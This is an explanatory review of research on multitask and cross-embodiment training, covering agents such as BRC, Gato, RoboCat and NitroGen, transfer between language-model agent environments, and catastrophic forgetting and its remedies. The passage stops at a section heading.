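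The difference in training probably explains much of the disagreement with Nauman and colleagues. The Decision Transformer copies the behaviour in a fixed set of recordings, while BRC collects new data as it acts, including data about its own mistakes. When Nauman and colleagues trained a version of BRC on recordings of 80 tasks, the version that collected its own data did nearly 20% better. The Decision Transformer also has to infer the task from a short sample of behaviour, whereas BRC is given a label for the task. Kong and colleagues also mixed many kinds of robots, while BRC's clearest gains came from tasks that share a body.

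### Sharing the physics instead of the goals

A robot at a junction may have to turn left in one task and right in another. An agent that learns only a policy and its value has to keep these goals separate, but turning left has the same physical result in both tasks. In *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason to share a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Each task's data can then improve the same predictions.

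They estimate the saving as follows. Let d_dyn be the amount of experience needed to learn the physics and d_rew the amount needed to learn what one task rewards. With K tasks, an agent with a shared world model needs about

d_dyn + K·d_rew,

while agents that share nothing need K·(d_dyn + d_rew). Suppose learning the physics takes 900,000 steps and learning each reward takes 100,000. For nine tasks, the shared model needs 1.8 million steps, and separate agents need 9 million.

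This calculation exaggerates the contrast with agents that have no world model. Liu and colleagues assume that interference prevents such agents from sharing anything useful, but BRC has no world model and still gained from extra tasks. Goals also conflict less when the agent knows which task it is doing, just as a task label removed the conflict in the one-parameter example. The calculation also leaves out the work of learning the policies, and the new agent still has a shared policy.

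Their agent, EZ-M, learns that policy more stably. It uses the world model to search through actions and trains the policy to imitate the best one found, so the policy learns from specific actions instead of from reward alone. With 16 million parameters, EZ-M matched or beat the best earlier results on 7 of 9 humanoid tasks and on 10 of 14 harder ones with hands. Liu and colleagues give BRC's size as a billion parameters, but its default critic has about 256 million. EZ-M's average performance on eight humanoid tasks rose as the number of tasks it trained on at once increased from one to four to nine, with the same total budget of experience. BRC was better at a difficult sitting task, perhaps because the contact between the robot's body parts is hard to predict.

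Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* that most of the benefit comes from learning to predict, not from planning with the predictions. Their agent, MR.Q, learns to predict the next state and reward as a side task that shapes its internal features, but it never uses these predictions to search for actions. Caruana used side tasks in a similar way in the steering network.

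They compared MR.Q with Newt, which, unlike MR.Q, plans with its world model. On 200 tasks, MR.Q learned faster at first, but both ended with similar scores. After brief further training on each of 28 new tasks, MR.Q averaged 0.62 and Newt 0.55. A simpler agent with no predictive side task matched or beat Newt in the four groups of tasks where Obando-Ceron and colleagues tested it, so part of MR.Q's lead over Newt does not come from prediction. Better evidence that prediction helps is that MR.Q beat the simpler agent in three of the four groups and tied with it in the fourth.

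### Games with no common physics

A shared world model helps only if the tasks take place in similar worlds. The ball in *Pong* and the submarine in *Seaquest* obey different rules, so learning how one moves is little help in predicting the other. In *One Model for All Tasks*, Pu, Niu and colleagues (2025) trained a shared world model on eight Atari games. It quickly mastered *Pong*, but its performance on *Seaquest* rose and then collapsed. At the same time, more of its neurons became dormant, whereas McLean and colleagues found fewer dormant neurons when they added tasks for a single robot arm. Pu and colleagues think that the easier games dominated the gradients. This resembles ray interference, in which an agent learns faster on the tasks it already does well.

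A mixture of experts gave better results. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also got better results with one, on a larger scale, in *Mixture-of-World Models*. They had found that a world model without experts failed to train properly on 26 games, even when they gave it the identity of the game. Giving the games separate image encoders did not solve the problem, so the games' different appearance was not the only cause.

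Three projects compared one shared agent with 26 separate ones on the same set of Atari games, with 100,000 steps of play per game. The table gives the agents' average scores, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human level. The projects used different methods, so only the two numbers within a row are comparable.

| Shared agent | 26 separate agents | One shared agent |
|---|---|---|
| World model without experts (Pu and colleagues) | 0.38 | 0.31 |
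| World model with experts (Pu and colleagues) | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Mixture of world models (Zhang and colleagues) | 1.14 | 1.10 |
| BRC (Nauman and colleagues) | 0.67 | 0.85 |

*Boxing* accounts for roughly four-fifths of BRC's advantage in average score, because the separate agent learned almost nothing there and the shared one scored well above human level. The separate agents did better on 15 of the 26 games, although one of those results may be a typo, since the paper prints identical scores for *Ms. Pac-Man* and *Kung-Fu Master*. In Pu and colleagues' test, the shared agent with experts had a slightly higher mean than the separate agents but a lower median (0.16 compared with 0.21).

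Zhang and colleagues emphasise that their shared agent takes up half as much storage as the 26 specialists combined. But it is about 13 times as large as any one specialist and performs slightly worse on average, so the saving matters only to someone who wants to play many of the games.

### Beyond simulated control

Most of this evidence comes from conditions that favour joint training. McLean and colleagues point out that Meta-World tasks are short, reward the agent at every step and give it exact positions instead of camera images. The tasks are also much more alike than Atari games. Some of BRC's tasks are harder because they reward the agent only for success, but they too take place in simulators, where experience is easy to collect and falling over does no damage. EZ-M's search through possible actions may also be too slow for a physical robot that has to react quickly.

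The methods for stabilising training are the findings most likely to apply elsewhere, because unequal reward scales and moving targets are general problems and BRC's remedies don't depend on the details of a particular robot. The size of the benefit from extra tasks is much less likely to carry over, because it depends on how much the tasks have in common. Reinforcement learning on language models differs even more, because the model already has some skill at most of its tasks when training starts.

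Even the humanoid agents that outperform specialists are narrow, since each can only control one simulated body. Nauman and colleagues found that tasks for the same body usually helped one another, while mixing different bodies helped in some cases and not in others. Developers who want a robot to walk better therefore have good reason to train it to climb and crawl as well, but these experiments provide no evidence that they should add unrelated skills such as chess or French.

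## What did Gato and later generalist agents show about transfer?

Gato, an agent DeepMind introduced in May 2022, showed that a single network can learn hundreds of tasks as different as playing Atari games, captioning photographs and stacking blocks with a robot arm. It provided much weaker evidence that learning one such task helps with the others. In Gato and later generalist agents, most of the measured benefit came from training on related tasks, such as other tasks for a robot arm or other games played with the same controller. Generalists tended to do better than specialists when data on a task were scarce and worse when data were plentiful.

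### One network for 604 tasks

In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained Gato, a model with 1.18 billion parameters, on 604 tasks by converting all the data into tokens. They split text into pieces of words and images into small squares, and rounded each joint angle or motor force to one of 1,024 levels. Gato learned to predict the next token, as a language model does, except that the loss counted only text and actions. To play a game, it receives the screen, outputs a token for a button press, and receives the next screen.

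Gato learned by imitation. For the simulated control tasks, as with Actor-Mimic, specialist agents first learned each task through reinforcement learning, and Gato then trained on recordings of their more successful attempts. Gato doesn't receive a task label, so it usually has to infer what to do from part of a recorded demonstration provided at the start.

Control tasks made up 85.3% of Gato's training sequences, and text and images made up the rest. Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 of the 604 control tasks, on a scale where 0% is random behavior and 100% is the performance of the specialist that supplied the recordings. So interference didn't prevent one network from learning a very wide range of skills. But 50% is a low threshold, and the Atari specialists still outperformed Gato. On the hardest level of a simple instruction-following game, Gato scored 75%, while two earlier agents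 trained only on that level scored 77% and 90%.

### Pretraining for four new tasks

To test whether this mixture helps an agent learn a new task, Reed and colleagues removed all data for four tasks from the training set. They compared four smaller versions of Gato, each with 364 million parameters. One was pretrained on all the remaining data, one only on data from the new task's domain, one only on text and images, and one not at all. They then fine-tuned each version on a limited number of demonstrations of the new task.

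| New task | Best pretraining | Text and images alone, compared with no pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole: swinging up a pole | All data | No benefit |
| Assembly with a simulated robot arm | All data, by a smaller margin | Worse |
| Collecting apples in a 3D world (DM Lab) | Same domain, with no gain from adding others | Better |
| *Boxing*, an Atari game | None | Worse |

On cartpole and assembly, pretraining on only the same domain came second to pretraining on all domains, so the other domains helped. This benefit probably came from other control tasks, because pretraining on text and images alone didn't help with either task. A version pretrained on all the control tasks without text and images would have settled this, but the experiment didn't include one.

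Cartpole and assembly give the agent numbers instead of pictures, which may be why pretraining on photographs didn't help there. The apple task uses fairly natural-looking pictures, and pretraining on only text and images did help. But pretraining on other tasks in the same 3D world was enough to bring the agent close to the maximum score, so other domains could add little.

On *Boxing*, the network that started from random weights did better than every pretrained one. Reed and colleagues suggest that the game looks too different from the rest of the data. This explains why pretraining didn't help, but not why it hurt. BRC's shared agent, however, had by far its largest advantage over a separate agent on *Boxing*. So whether training on other games helps with *Boxing* must depend on how the agent learns as well as on what the game looks like.

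These tests had only one new task per domain, so a different Atari game might have changed the result. They also used few demonstrations, which is when pretraining is most likely to help. This makes the harm on *Boxing* more striking, but it also means the gains on cartpole and assembly might have disappeared with more demonstrations.

### Gato against specialists

Reed and colleagues also trained a network of Gato's full size on Atari alone. It beat the average human on 44 of 51 games, compared with 23 for Gato. On the other seven games, the training recordings came from agents that played below human level, so the Atari network did about as well as it could by imitating them.

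This is a large drop from an equal-size baseline, but the comparison can't identify the cause. Gato may have been too small to learn Atari along with its other tasks. The researchers favor this explanation, and they had kept Gato small so that it could control a real robot without delays. Another possible cause is that only 9.5% of Gato's training was on these games. And if Atari is too different from the other data, Gato's parameters were divided among many domains without any benefit to its Atari performance.

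Too little training on Atari is probably not the whole explanation. Gato trained for a million steps on batches of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 524 billion tokens. About 50 billion of those were Atari tokens, but the recordings contain only 1.26 billion, so Gato went through them about 40 times. Two experiments could separate the causes: training a larger Gato on the same mixture would test capacity, and limiting an Atari specialist to 50 billion tokens would test the effect of the amount of training.

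A specialist can also be much smaller than a generalist. Reed and colleagues trained one with 79 million parameters on all 50 Meta-World tasks, and it succeeded 96.6% of the time. Gato, which is 15 times as large, exceeded 90% of the specialist score on only 3 of the 45 Meta-World tasks it learned. The two agents used different recordings and different measures of success, so the gap doesn't measure interference.

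Gato's best result came from a new task on a real robot. Gato had learned to stack red blocks on blue ones, and the researchers fine-tuned it on 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green. It succeeded 60% of the time. A network trained from scratch on the new task succeeded once in 200 attempts (0.5%).

This shows that pretraining helped a lot, but not that the Atari or text data contributed to the benefit. Gato's pretraining data included about 387,000 successful stacks in simulation and 15,000 on the real robot, so a network pretrained only on stacking might have adapted just as well. The researchers also improved Gato's performance by adding simulated demonstrations of the new task during fine-tuning. They don't say whether the network trained from scratch was given these demonstrations too.

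### RoboCat keeps to robot arms

*RoboCat* (Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues, 2023) used Gato's design for a narrower agent that only controls robot arms. The agent was trained on 240 tasks, such as stacking, lifting fruit and fitting gears onto pegs, with two kinds of arm. It receives an image of the finished task as its goal.

They first trained a limited version on building structures from blocks and gears. With 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, it succeeded 88% of the time, compared with Gato's 60%. With only 100 demonstrations, it reached 82%. The two agents also differ in other ways, including how they process images, so the narrower training data may not explain the gap. Still, an agent that had never learned to chat or play *Pong* adapted better than one that had, so those skills probably weren't responsible for much of Gato's success.

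Adding more robot tasks did help. The full RoboCat outperformed the limited version on the tasks both had learned, and it adapted better to putting fruit into a bowl and taking it out, presumably because it had practiced lifting fruit. Bousmalis and colleagues call this positive transfer. Some of the added data came from close variants of the original tasks, including more stacking on real robots, so the result shows that related tasks help one another but provides little evidence about distant ones.

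The RoboCat paper compared its agent with specialists made by fine-tuning existing vision networks on one task at a time. It tested 59 such networks and kept the best two as baselines. RoboCat did better on most tasks, with the clearest advantage on real robots, for which data were limited. It was also three to six times as large as the baselines. A version of RoboCat with 364 million parameters, slightly smaller than the larger baseline, at least matched the specialists at building pyramids but was worse at building towers. Size therefore determined whether the shared agent beat the specialists on some of the harder tasks, as we would expect if tasks compete for capacity.

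On a standard test of stacking with real robots, the generalists RoboCat and Gato averaged 80% and 78%, close to the 79% of an earlier stacking specialist. A generalist that matches a specialist on average can still be the wrong choice for a particular job, because success rates can vary widely between tasks. On one set of shapes, RoboCat succeeded 87% of the time and Gato 58%, while on another RoboCat scored 68% and Gato 96%.

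### One model for many robots

PaLM-E, a large 2023 vision-language model for robots, avoids most of the problem of sharing motor skills. Bousmalis and colleagues describe it as generating instructions, such as "Pick the green rice chip bag from the drawer", that pretrained controllers carry out. Knowledge from text and photographs can help such a system choose the next step, but it doesn't have to improve the robot's grip.

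Open X-Embodiment, a collection of recordings from many kinds of robot, allowed a more direct test of transfer. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, RT-1-X, a model trained on the pooled recordings, beat the original method in four of five domains with little data. In domains with plenty of data, it did not beat RT-1, the same kind of model trained for one robot. Chang and colleagues similarly found that text from other languages helped most when the target language had little text of its own.

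More recent generalist robot models come closer to matching specialists. *Being-H0.5* (2026) compares a model shared by several robots with versions adapted to one robot each. The specialists did best on most types of task, but the shared model was close behind and sometimes won when the robots' tasks overlapped. Both had the same broad pretraining, which included data from people and robots. Without it, the shared model fell well behind its specialist. This suggests that broad pretraining reduces the performance lost by sharing one model among robots. The specialists also benefited from that pretraining, so the result doesn't show that a shared model is best.

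Transfer also depends on the quality of the data. *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026) reports that a shared model matched separate ones when trained on recordings of expert behavior. When 70% of the data came from poor attempts, sharing helped four-legged robots, which supplied the most data, but caused negative transfer for other robots. Poor data did not have this effect on models trained separately. One possible reason is that a good movement for one robot can look like a bad one for another, so the shared model needs clean examples to tell them apart.

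Some researchers test whether a robot can do a task that only other robots have practiced. These tests can't include a specialist baseline, because a specialist would have no demonstrations to learn from. *π0.7* (2026) reports that a model trained to bag shirts with a two-armed robot could also do it with a single-armed one, using a strategy suited to one arm. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned on 6,000 demonstrations from one robot and 130 from another. The model succeeded 55% of the time on four tasks that the second robot had never practiced.

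The Qwen result depended on how the researchers described movements to the model. In the successful version, both robots used the same format for their actions, including the position of the gripper. Two versions with less unified formats succeeded only 7.5% and 12.5% of the time. So even a skill that isn't specific to one robot may fail to transfer if the data format obscures what the robots have in common.

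When the formats do match, transfer may depend more on the task than on the robot. *LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts* (2026) measured how much a model drew on earlier skills when learning a new task, and found that similar tasks contributed more than tasks from the same robot. With only 10 demonstrations, the model also drew on less relevant skills, but with 50 it relied more on the closest matches. Less relevant skills seem to be most useful when demonstrations are scarce.

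### Games that share a controller

Multi-Game Decision Transformers, from the same year as Gato, trained one model on 41 Atari games and then fine-tuned it on five others. The games were all for the same console, but their rules and the effects of the buttons differed. Later projects used much larger collections of games with standard controls.

*NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) trained a 500-million-parameter model on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. It used videos that show the player's controller on screen, so that software could recover the button presses. Actions in every game use the same format of 16 buttons and two joysticks.

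To test transfer, they left one game out of pretraining, then fine-tuned the model on a limited amount of play from that game. For comparison, they trained a specialist with an identical network from scratch on the same data for the same time. They repeated the test with a second game. Pretraining raised the task completion rate by 10% on average across the different amounts of data. With 30 hours of play, the gain reached 52% on one type of task. These gains are relative, so a rise from 40% to 44% counts as 10%.

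The gains were real but modest for such a large collection of games. One of the two test games was a 3D action role-playing game, and action role-playing games made up 34.9% of the pretraining hours, so the relevant experience may have come largely from similar games. The comparison also leaves out the compute used for pretraining. That is right for someone who can download the finished model, but it means the comparison doesn't show that training on 1,000 games is the most compute-efficient way to play one well.

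Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 started from a Gemini language model. The researchers fine-tuned it on play from several 3D worlds and mixed in ordinary Gemini training data, which they found crucial for preserving its other abilities. *SIMA 2* (2025) reports that the agent did much better than its predecessor, SIMA 1, in two games held out of this training, *Minecraft* and the Viking survival game *ASKA*.

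SIMA 2's improvement over SIMA 1 doesn't show how much the games helped one another, because SIMA 2 also added Gemini at its core. Gemini had already learned a lot about *Minecraft* from the internet before the agent played any games. *ASKA* is a better test because it came out only in 2024, though its players gather resources, craft tools and build, as they do in many of the training games. For anyone who only wants an agent to play *ASKA*, the relevant baseline would be a specialist trained on that game alone.

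Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, describe a controlled experiment that helps explain these results. Researchers trained game agents in 120 configurations, varying the amount of data, the variety of worlds and the size of the model. More data improved performance in the worlds the agents trained on, while training on a wider variety of worlds helped in related worlds but did little for distant ones. Early in training, the agents improved almost everywhere, apparently because they were learning to use the controls. Later gains came from knowledge of particular worlds and carried over only to similar ones.

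Varied pretraining can also help a model learn new tasks quickly without making it better at them immediately. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) tested models that predict the next frame of a game. After a short period of training on each unfamiliar game, a model pretrained on 20 games predicted 34.0% of frames exactly, compared with 29.2% for a model pretrained on four games with a similar amount of data. Before that short training, no model got more than 3% of frames right. The researchers ran the pretraining only once and tested on five games, so the gap between the two models is uncertain.

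### Language-model agents in unfamiliar environments

Training a language model as an agent in one environment can improve or harm its performance in others. We might expect it to help because language models can already read instructions and write commands before this training.

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter language model in one of four text environments and tested it in all four. The environments were ALFWorld (household chores), WebShop (online shopping), Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) and SciWorld (tasks in a simulated laboratory). The researchers had first fine-tuned the model on examples from every environment except Sokoban. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three runs.

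| Trained with RL on | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

Every model improved in its own environment and got worse in the other three, although some of the declines were small. The largest relative decline was in SciWorld after training on ALFWorld, even though the researchers describe the two as similar kinds of task in different settings. The model may have learned household commands and habits that don't work in the laboratory. Training on Amazon reviews similarly made a model much worse at Flipkart reviews, so close similarity between tasks doesn't guarantee positive transfer.

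Liu and colleagues looked for features of a training environment that limit the harm to performance in other environments. Training on Sokoban or SciWorld did the least harm, and both combine fairly long descriptions of the current state with tasks that take many steps. WebShop has long descriptions but needs less planning, while ALFWorld's descriptions are about half as long as those of the others. Realism didn't seem to matter, because training on Sokoban, an abstract box puzzle, hurt performance in SciWorld less than training on ALFWorld, which is set in a realistic household.

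With only four environments, many other features could produce the same ranking, and Liu and colleagues call this evidence indicative rather than conclusive. Their measure of planning, the average number of steps per attempt, is also imprecise because it counts every failure as 50 steps. An environment can therefore appear to need more planning just because the model often fails there. ALFWorld and SciWorld average 42.0 and 43.5 steps, a small difference on which to base an explanation.

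Researchers tested the effect of long descriptions more directly by adding irrelevant details, such as the color of a wall, during training. This raised the combined score in environments the model had not trained in by 5.7% to 33.4%, depending on the training environment. But eight of the nine individual scores stayed below the starting model's, so the extra details reduced negative transfer without producing much positive transfer.

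The earlier fine-tuning also affected which skills survived later training. Training on Sokoban lowered the WebShop score from 34.4 to 15.0 in the model without fine-tuning, but only from 38.3 to 34.0 in the fine-tuned model. The effect was reversed for Sokoban, which was not in the fine-tuning data. Training on WebShop lowered the fine-tuned model's Sokoban score from 14.1 to 9.0 but barely changed the other model's score. Fine-tuning a model on a few environments can thus make its performance in others more vulnerable to later training.

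*Gym-V* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) found much more positive transfer in vision-language models trained on visual puzzles. The researchers trained a model on each of six categories, including logic, geometry and graphs. When they tested the models on the categories they had not trained on, only five of the 30 scores fell. Three of those drops came from training on geometry, including the largest, from 7.5 to 4.1 on multi-step puzzles.

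Meng and colleagues conclude that broad categories transfer well and narrow ones can hurt. They suggest that many geometry problems require only a single estimate from a picture, so the model learns to answer at once when it should work through several steps. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. Their ranking of the categories is also less reliable than it looks, because it includes how much training on each category improves performance on that same category. Without those gains, the supposedly broad "cognition" category falls from first place to fifth, partly because training on any other category also raised the cognition score. Geometry remains last, though training on it still helps the other categories more than it hurts them overall.

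The same project trained models on four multi-turn games. After a model mastered *FrozenLake*, in which the player crosses a grid without falling into holes, its score on the number puzzle *2048* fell slightly, from 0.2 to −2.5. Training on *2048*, however, raised the *FrozenLake* score from 0.3 to 26.0.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports the most encouraging result. Its model predicts how an environment will respond to an agent, such as the text that a computer terminal will print after a command. The researchers trained a general-purpose model with reinforcement learning on terminal data alone and tested its predictions in three other domains.

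| Domain | Before | After training on terminal data | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 32.8 | 47.0 | +14.2 |
| Software engineering | 52.0 | 63.5 | +11.5 |
| Web search | 20.2 | 32.0 | +11.8 |
| Calls to external tools | 53.5 | 58.5 | +5.0 |

The gains in software engineering and search were almost as large as the gain in the terminal domain itself. But the baseline is the same model before this training, so we can't tell whether a specialist in web search would have predicted search results better. The scores measure how well the model predicts an environment, not how well it completes tasks there.

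### Why some training carried over

These models started with different amounts of relevant training. The Qwen model had never learned to predict environments, and most of its improvement outside the terminal domain could have come from learning what such a prediction should look like. The gains appeared within the first 10 of 100 training steps, which fits this explanation. *FrozenLake* scores also started near zero and rose whichever game the model trained on. Liu and colleagues' model had already learned the basics of three environments, so it had less to gain from general practice and more to lose. Prior training can't fully explain the difference, because training on WebShop also hurt ALFWorld performance in a model that had never been fine-tuned on ALFWorld.

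The form of the task probably matters too. Qwen's researchers put every domain into one format of actions and responses, and the single-turn puzzles in *Gym-V* all involve answering a question about a picture. But each of the four text environments has its own commands. A habit such as opening every cupboard helps in a household but is useless in a box puzzle. NitroGen's shared controller and Qwen-RobotManip's shared action format also made it easier to reuse what the model had learned.

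Varied training data can stop a model from relying on habits that work in only one setting. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes adding new environments, such as different apps, from changing the structure of existing ones. Changing the structure improved success even in software projects and apps the agent had never seen. Developers can therefore get some of the benefit of variety without leaving their domain, which matters because they can obtain only a limited number of real software projects.

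Different tasks may also conflict less in their predictions than in their goals, as with EZ-M's shared world model. For example, a mistyped command produces an error whether the user is repairing a program or organizing files. *Qwen-AgentWorld* provides some evidence that learning to predict such responses helps agents act. Training a model to predict responses before training it as an agent raised its scores by 11.3 and 9.7 points on two tests of everyday computer work that the prediction training had not covered.

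## Why do models forget, and do larger ones forget less?

A network forgets when training on new data changes parameters that its old skills depend on, with no old data in the training mix to counteract those changes. Larger pretrained models often forget less, but the training method and the choice of data matter more than size. Some skills that seem lost are still in the model and come back with a different prompt or a little retraining.

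### The addition experiment

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated catastrophic forgetting in 1989 by teaching a small network to add. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes how they first trained it on 17 sums in which one of the numbers is 1, such as 4 + 1, until it got them all right. They then trained it on 17 sums in which one of the numbers is 2. Within five rounds of the new training, accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20%. After five more rounds it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network couldn't answer any of them.

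Researchers had expected some interference, since people gradually forget old material when they learn new material. In a 1959 experiment, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory of the first pairs faded slowly. When McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task, it forgot the first pairs abruptly.

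French attributes forgetting to the shared weights that make neural networks useful. A network uses the same weights for many examples, so it can apply what it learns from one sum to another, but learning 4 + 2 also changes the weights that produce the answer to 4 + 1. The earlier one-parameter model is an extreme case. Training on both tasks together left each with a loss of 1, but training on task A and then B would end at w = −1, where B's loss is 0 and A's is 4.

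Several early remedies made the network use only a few of its units for each example, so that old and new learning overlapped less. This reduced forgetting, but the networks generalised worse to new examples.

### What changes inside a language model

Much of a language model's forgetting can occur in parameters that are hardly used for the new data. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) trained several English-language models on Korean text and froze different groups of parameters to see which ones caused the forgetting. The most important group was the output embeddings with the smallest gradients. Output embeddings are the lists of numbers from which a model computes each token's probability. Freezing this group removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five of six models, and the models learned Korean just as well. Freezing an equal number of parameters in the body of those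 five models removed only 0.4% to 12.3%.

During training on Korean, most English word pieces are never the correct next token, so every step makes them slightly less likely. Each of these gradients is tiny, but they all push in the same direction. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, divides each gradient by its typical size, so even a tiny gradient g produces a step of about

g / (|g| + ε)

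times the full step size. If g is 10⁻⁷ and ε has its default value of 10⁻⁸, the step is 91% of full size. Raising ε to 10⁻⁴ cuts it to 0.1%, while a parameter with a gradient of 10⁻² still takes 99% of a full step. Han and colleagues made this change for the output layer alone. It removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven of eight settings, with models of up to 12 billion parameters. In the eighth, a very small model had collapsed entirely, and the change didn't help.

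New datasets could also be ranked by their risk of causing forgetting before any training, using the share of the old text made up of tokens that are rare in the new data. This share was 34% for mathematics, 56% for code and 63% for Korean. Training a 410-million-parameter model on these datasets raised its loss on other text by 0.043, 0.080 and 0.657, respectively. Korean raised the loss about eight times as much as code despite having only a slightly higher share, so the share predicts the order of the losses but not their size.

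The remedy works best when the new data lack much of the old vocabulary. When Han and colleagues fine-tuned models on English instructions, the remedy removed only 6% to 15% of the forgetting. More of the forgetting came from changes in the feed-forward layers, but freezing those layers also made the models learn less.

### Replaying old data and protecting important weights

The most direct remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes old data into the new training. Drayson (2026), in the *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, used it while training Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA's open model with 120 billion parameters, in Welsh and computer-terminal skills. About 22% of the training examples were replay. Some came from Nemotron's original training data, and the unmodified model generated the rest. The score on terminal tasks rose from 43.6 to 52.7, and accuracy on 50 simple science questions in Welsh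 rose from 54% to 72%. The score on school mathematics hardly changed, going from 93.56 to 94.01.

Drayson credits replay for this, but did not train a 120-billion-parameter version without it. The training also changed only small add-on matrices, which itself limits forgetting. Trials on a 4-billion-parameter model were less successful. The score for following instructions fell from 88.7 to 86.1 without synthetic replay and to 88.2 with it, but the mathematics score fell from 85.8 to 81.7 without it and to 81.1 with it. The synthetic replay consisted of chat and instruction-following prompts, so it may have protected mainly those skills. Other training settings also changed between the trials, so small differences are hard to interpret.

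Developers often can't get a model's original training data. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, also object that the amount of data to store and replay grows with the number of tasks. Their alternative, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), protects the weights that matter most to the old task. After training on task A, the network trains on task B with the loss

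L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2) · F_i · (θ_i − θ*_A,i)².

Here θ_i is a parameter's current value, θ*_A,i is its value after task A, and λ sets how much the old task matters. F_i, the Fisher information, estimates how sharply task A's loss rises when that parameter moves. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each parameter back toward its old value, and the spring is stiffer for parameters that matter more to task A.

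Suppose a network has two parameters, both at 0 after task A. Task A's loss is 5θ₁² + 0.05θ₂², so it depends strongly on the first parameter (F₁ = 10) and weakly on the second (F₂ = 0.1). Task B's loss is (θ₁ + θ₂ − 2)², which is zero whenever the two parameters add up to 2. With λ = 1, the results are as follows.

| Penalty while training on B | θ₁ | θ₂ | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
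| None | 1 | 1 | 5.05 | 0 |
| Two equally stiff springs (F = 5.05 each) | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.99 | 1.25 |
| EWC | 0.02 | 1.89 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

EWC solves B by changing almost only the parameter that A doesn't need. In this example the penalty equals A's true loss, so EWC gives the same answer as joint training. In a real network the penalty approximates A's loss only near the old solution, and EWC can't help if B needs different values for the parameters that A needs.

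Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on a series of handwritten-digit recognition tasks, each with the pixels scrambled in a different order. Ordinary training on later tasks made the network forget the earlier ones. Penalizing changes to all weights equally preserved more of the old task but stopped the network from learning the new one properly, while EWC allowed it to learn many tasks in sequence with only a modest rise in errors. They also trained agents on ten Atari games in turn, capping the score for each game at 1, which represented human level. Ordinary training never reached a total score of 1 because the agent never played more than one game well. Agents with EWC learned several games, helped by a separate store of recent play for each game and a few game-specific parameters.

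Developers can also pretrain a model in a way that makes it forget less later. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) used an optimizer that moves toward parameter values around which the loss rises slowly, so that later changes to the parameters do less damage. In one comparison of models that had learned a code dataset equally well, those pretrained this way had forgotten 80% less. Adding EWC during fine-tuning improved the results further. The models had at most 150 million parameters, so it's unclear how much of the benefit would remain in large models.

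### The conflicting evidence on size

*Effect of Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer, 2022) found that larger pretrained networks forgot less when they learned one set of image classes after another. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) points out that scale did not help the networks that started from random weights. According to *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), Ramasesh and colleagues suggested that a larger pretrained model's internal representations are closer to perpendicular, so changing one disturbs the others less.

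A much older result is consistent with the importance of pretraining. French describes experiments from 1993 in which small networks first trained on random samples from a domain with regular patterns. When the networks later learned new examples from that domain, they no longer showed catastrophic forgetting, probably because the new examples resembled ones they could already handle.

Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, indirectly support the idea that large networks have more room to keep old and new learning apart. They trained image classifiers on random labels and then mostly on real ones. In wider networks, the units most active on the first task were generally less likely to be among the most active on the second, and the early training did less harm to the later task. The support is indirect because they measured how well the networks learned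 new material, not how much old material they kept. In language models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters, starting with code, mathematics or another language made the models worse at English at every size. However, Harwani and Zheng increased the training data along with model size, so the larger models did not necessarily have more room for what they had to learn.

In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models of about 1 to 7 billion parameters on a series of instruction-following tasks. The larger models forgot more, which is the opposite of what Ramasesh and colleagues found.

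The two experiments differ in both the training and what there was to lose. Ramasesh and colleagues taught each network the old image classes themselves before moving on to new ones. Luo and colleagues tested general knowledge and reasoning from pretraining, and the larger language models started with higher scores. On a multiple-choice test with k options, a model that scores a and guesses whenever it doesn't know really knows only a share

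(k·a − 1) / (k − 1)

of the answers. Suppose a small model falls from 30% to 26% on a test with four options, and a large one falls from 60% to 50%. The large model has lost more points, and also a larger share of its starting score (17% compared with 13%). But the small model's real knowledge has fallen from 6.7% of the answers to 1.3%, while the large model's has fallen from 46.7% to 33.3%. The small model has forgotten 80% of what it knew and the large one 29%.

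This could explain some of the increase Luo and colleagues found, though it doesn't prove that their larger models kept a greater share of their knowledge. The loss still matters, because a user of the large model would notice a drop of 10 points.

### Forgetting in widely used models

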